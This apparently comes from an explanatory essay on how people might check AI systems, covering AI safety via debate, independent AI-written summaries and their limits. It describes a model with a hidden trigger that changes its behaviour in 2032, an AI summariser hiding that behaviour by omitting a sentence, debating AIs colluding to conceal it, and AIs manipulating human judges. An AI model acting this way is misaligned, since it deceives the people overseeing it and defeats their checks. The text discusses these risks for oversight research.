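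In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. Each system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's explanation, so the judge does not have to find them. This works only if exposing a false claim is easier than defending it when the judge knows much less than either debater. Yampolskiy is surprised that anyone would make people the target of competing explanations, given how well such systems might manipulate them.

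All of these checks are weakest for rare behaviour. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Predictions based on a summary that left this out would be correct in every test before then, unless someone tested the model with that date. An AI writing the summary could hide the behaviour by omitting one sentence. The other AI in a debate could reveal it, but only if it had found the behaviour and did not want to hide it too.

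Developers could ask several AI systems to write summaries independently, much as the verifiers of the Riemann proof ran several checkers. But those checkers apply precise rules of logic, and nobody has written equally precise rules for judging whether a summary is faithful. AI systems also learn from much of the same text, so several could easily make the same mistake.
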